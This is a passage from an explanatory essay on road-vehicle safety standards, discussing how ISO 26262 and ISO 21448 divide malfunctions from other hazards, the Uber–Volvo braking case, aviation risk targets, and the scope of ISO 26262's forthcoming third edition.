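The objection to separate standards is that they leave nobody responsible for some risks. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking was not a failure of Volvo's system or of Uber's. A robotaxi can block an ambulance without malfunctioning or hitting anyone. Even specialists can confuse what each standard covers. In a review of ISO 21448, Patel and colleagues describe the standard's guidelines as covering "software and hardware failures", which fall under ISO 26262.

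Civil aviation offers some evidence that one process can cover both failures and hazards that arise without them. According to Putze and colleagues, its risk assessments address failures as well as topics comparable to those in ISO 21448, and set numerical targets. Failure conditions classed as catastrophic must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But the method may not transfer easily to city streets, where unexpected situations are more common than in controlled airspace with trained pilots.

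It is probably best for whoever is responsible for the whole vehicle to use a general definition of safety, and for particular analyses below that level to use narrower ones. Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 26262 could keep more restrictive terms, as long as a company using the wider definitions can still comply. The UN regulation similarly requires the manufacturer to argue that the whole system is safe, whatever standards its suppliers follow. This makes someone responsible for the risks that the narrower definitions leave out, though they may still miss them.

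The committee behind ISO 26262 is keeping the standard's scope limited to malfunctions. A 12-week ballot on parts of the third edition opened on 14 October 2026. One of the drafts, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), still addresses "possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" and excludes "nominal performance". The March working draft of the vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2026), had the same scope. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA expected the third edition to be published in late 2027.

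The meaning of "item" is less settled. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) notes that the standard was written with separate systems in mind, such as brakes or steering, while newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. On its project page *Road vehicles* (2024), the German standards body DIN lists the third volume, formerly "Concept phase", under the working title "Product development at the item level". If engineers come to treat the whole car as the item, a single analysis could cover both Uber's software and the Volvo braking system it switched off, but with the scope unchanged, they would still look only for malfunctions.
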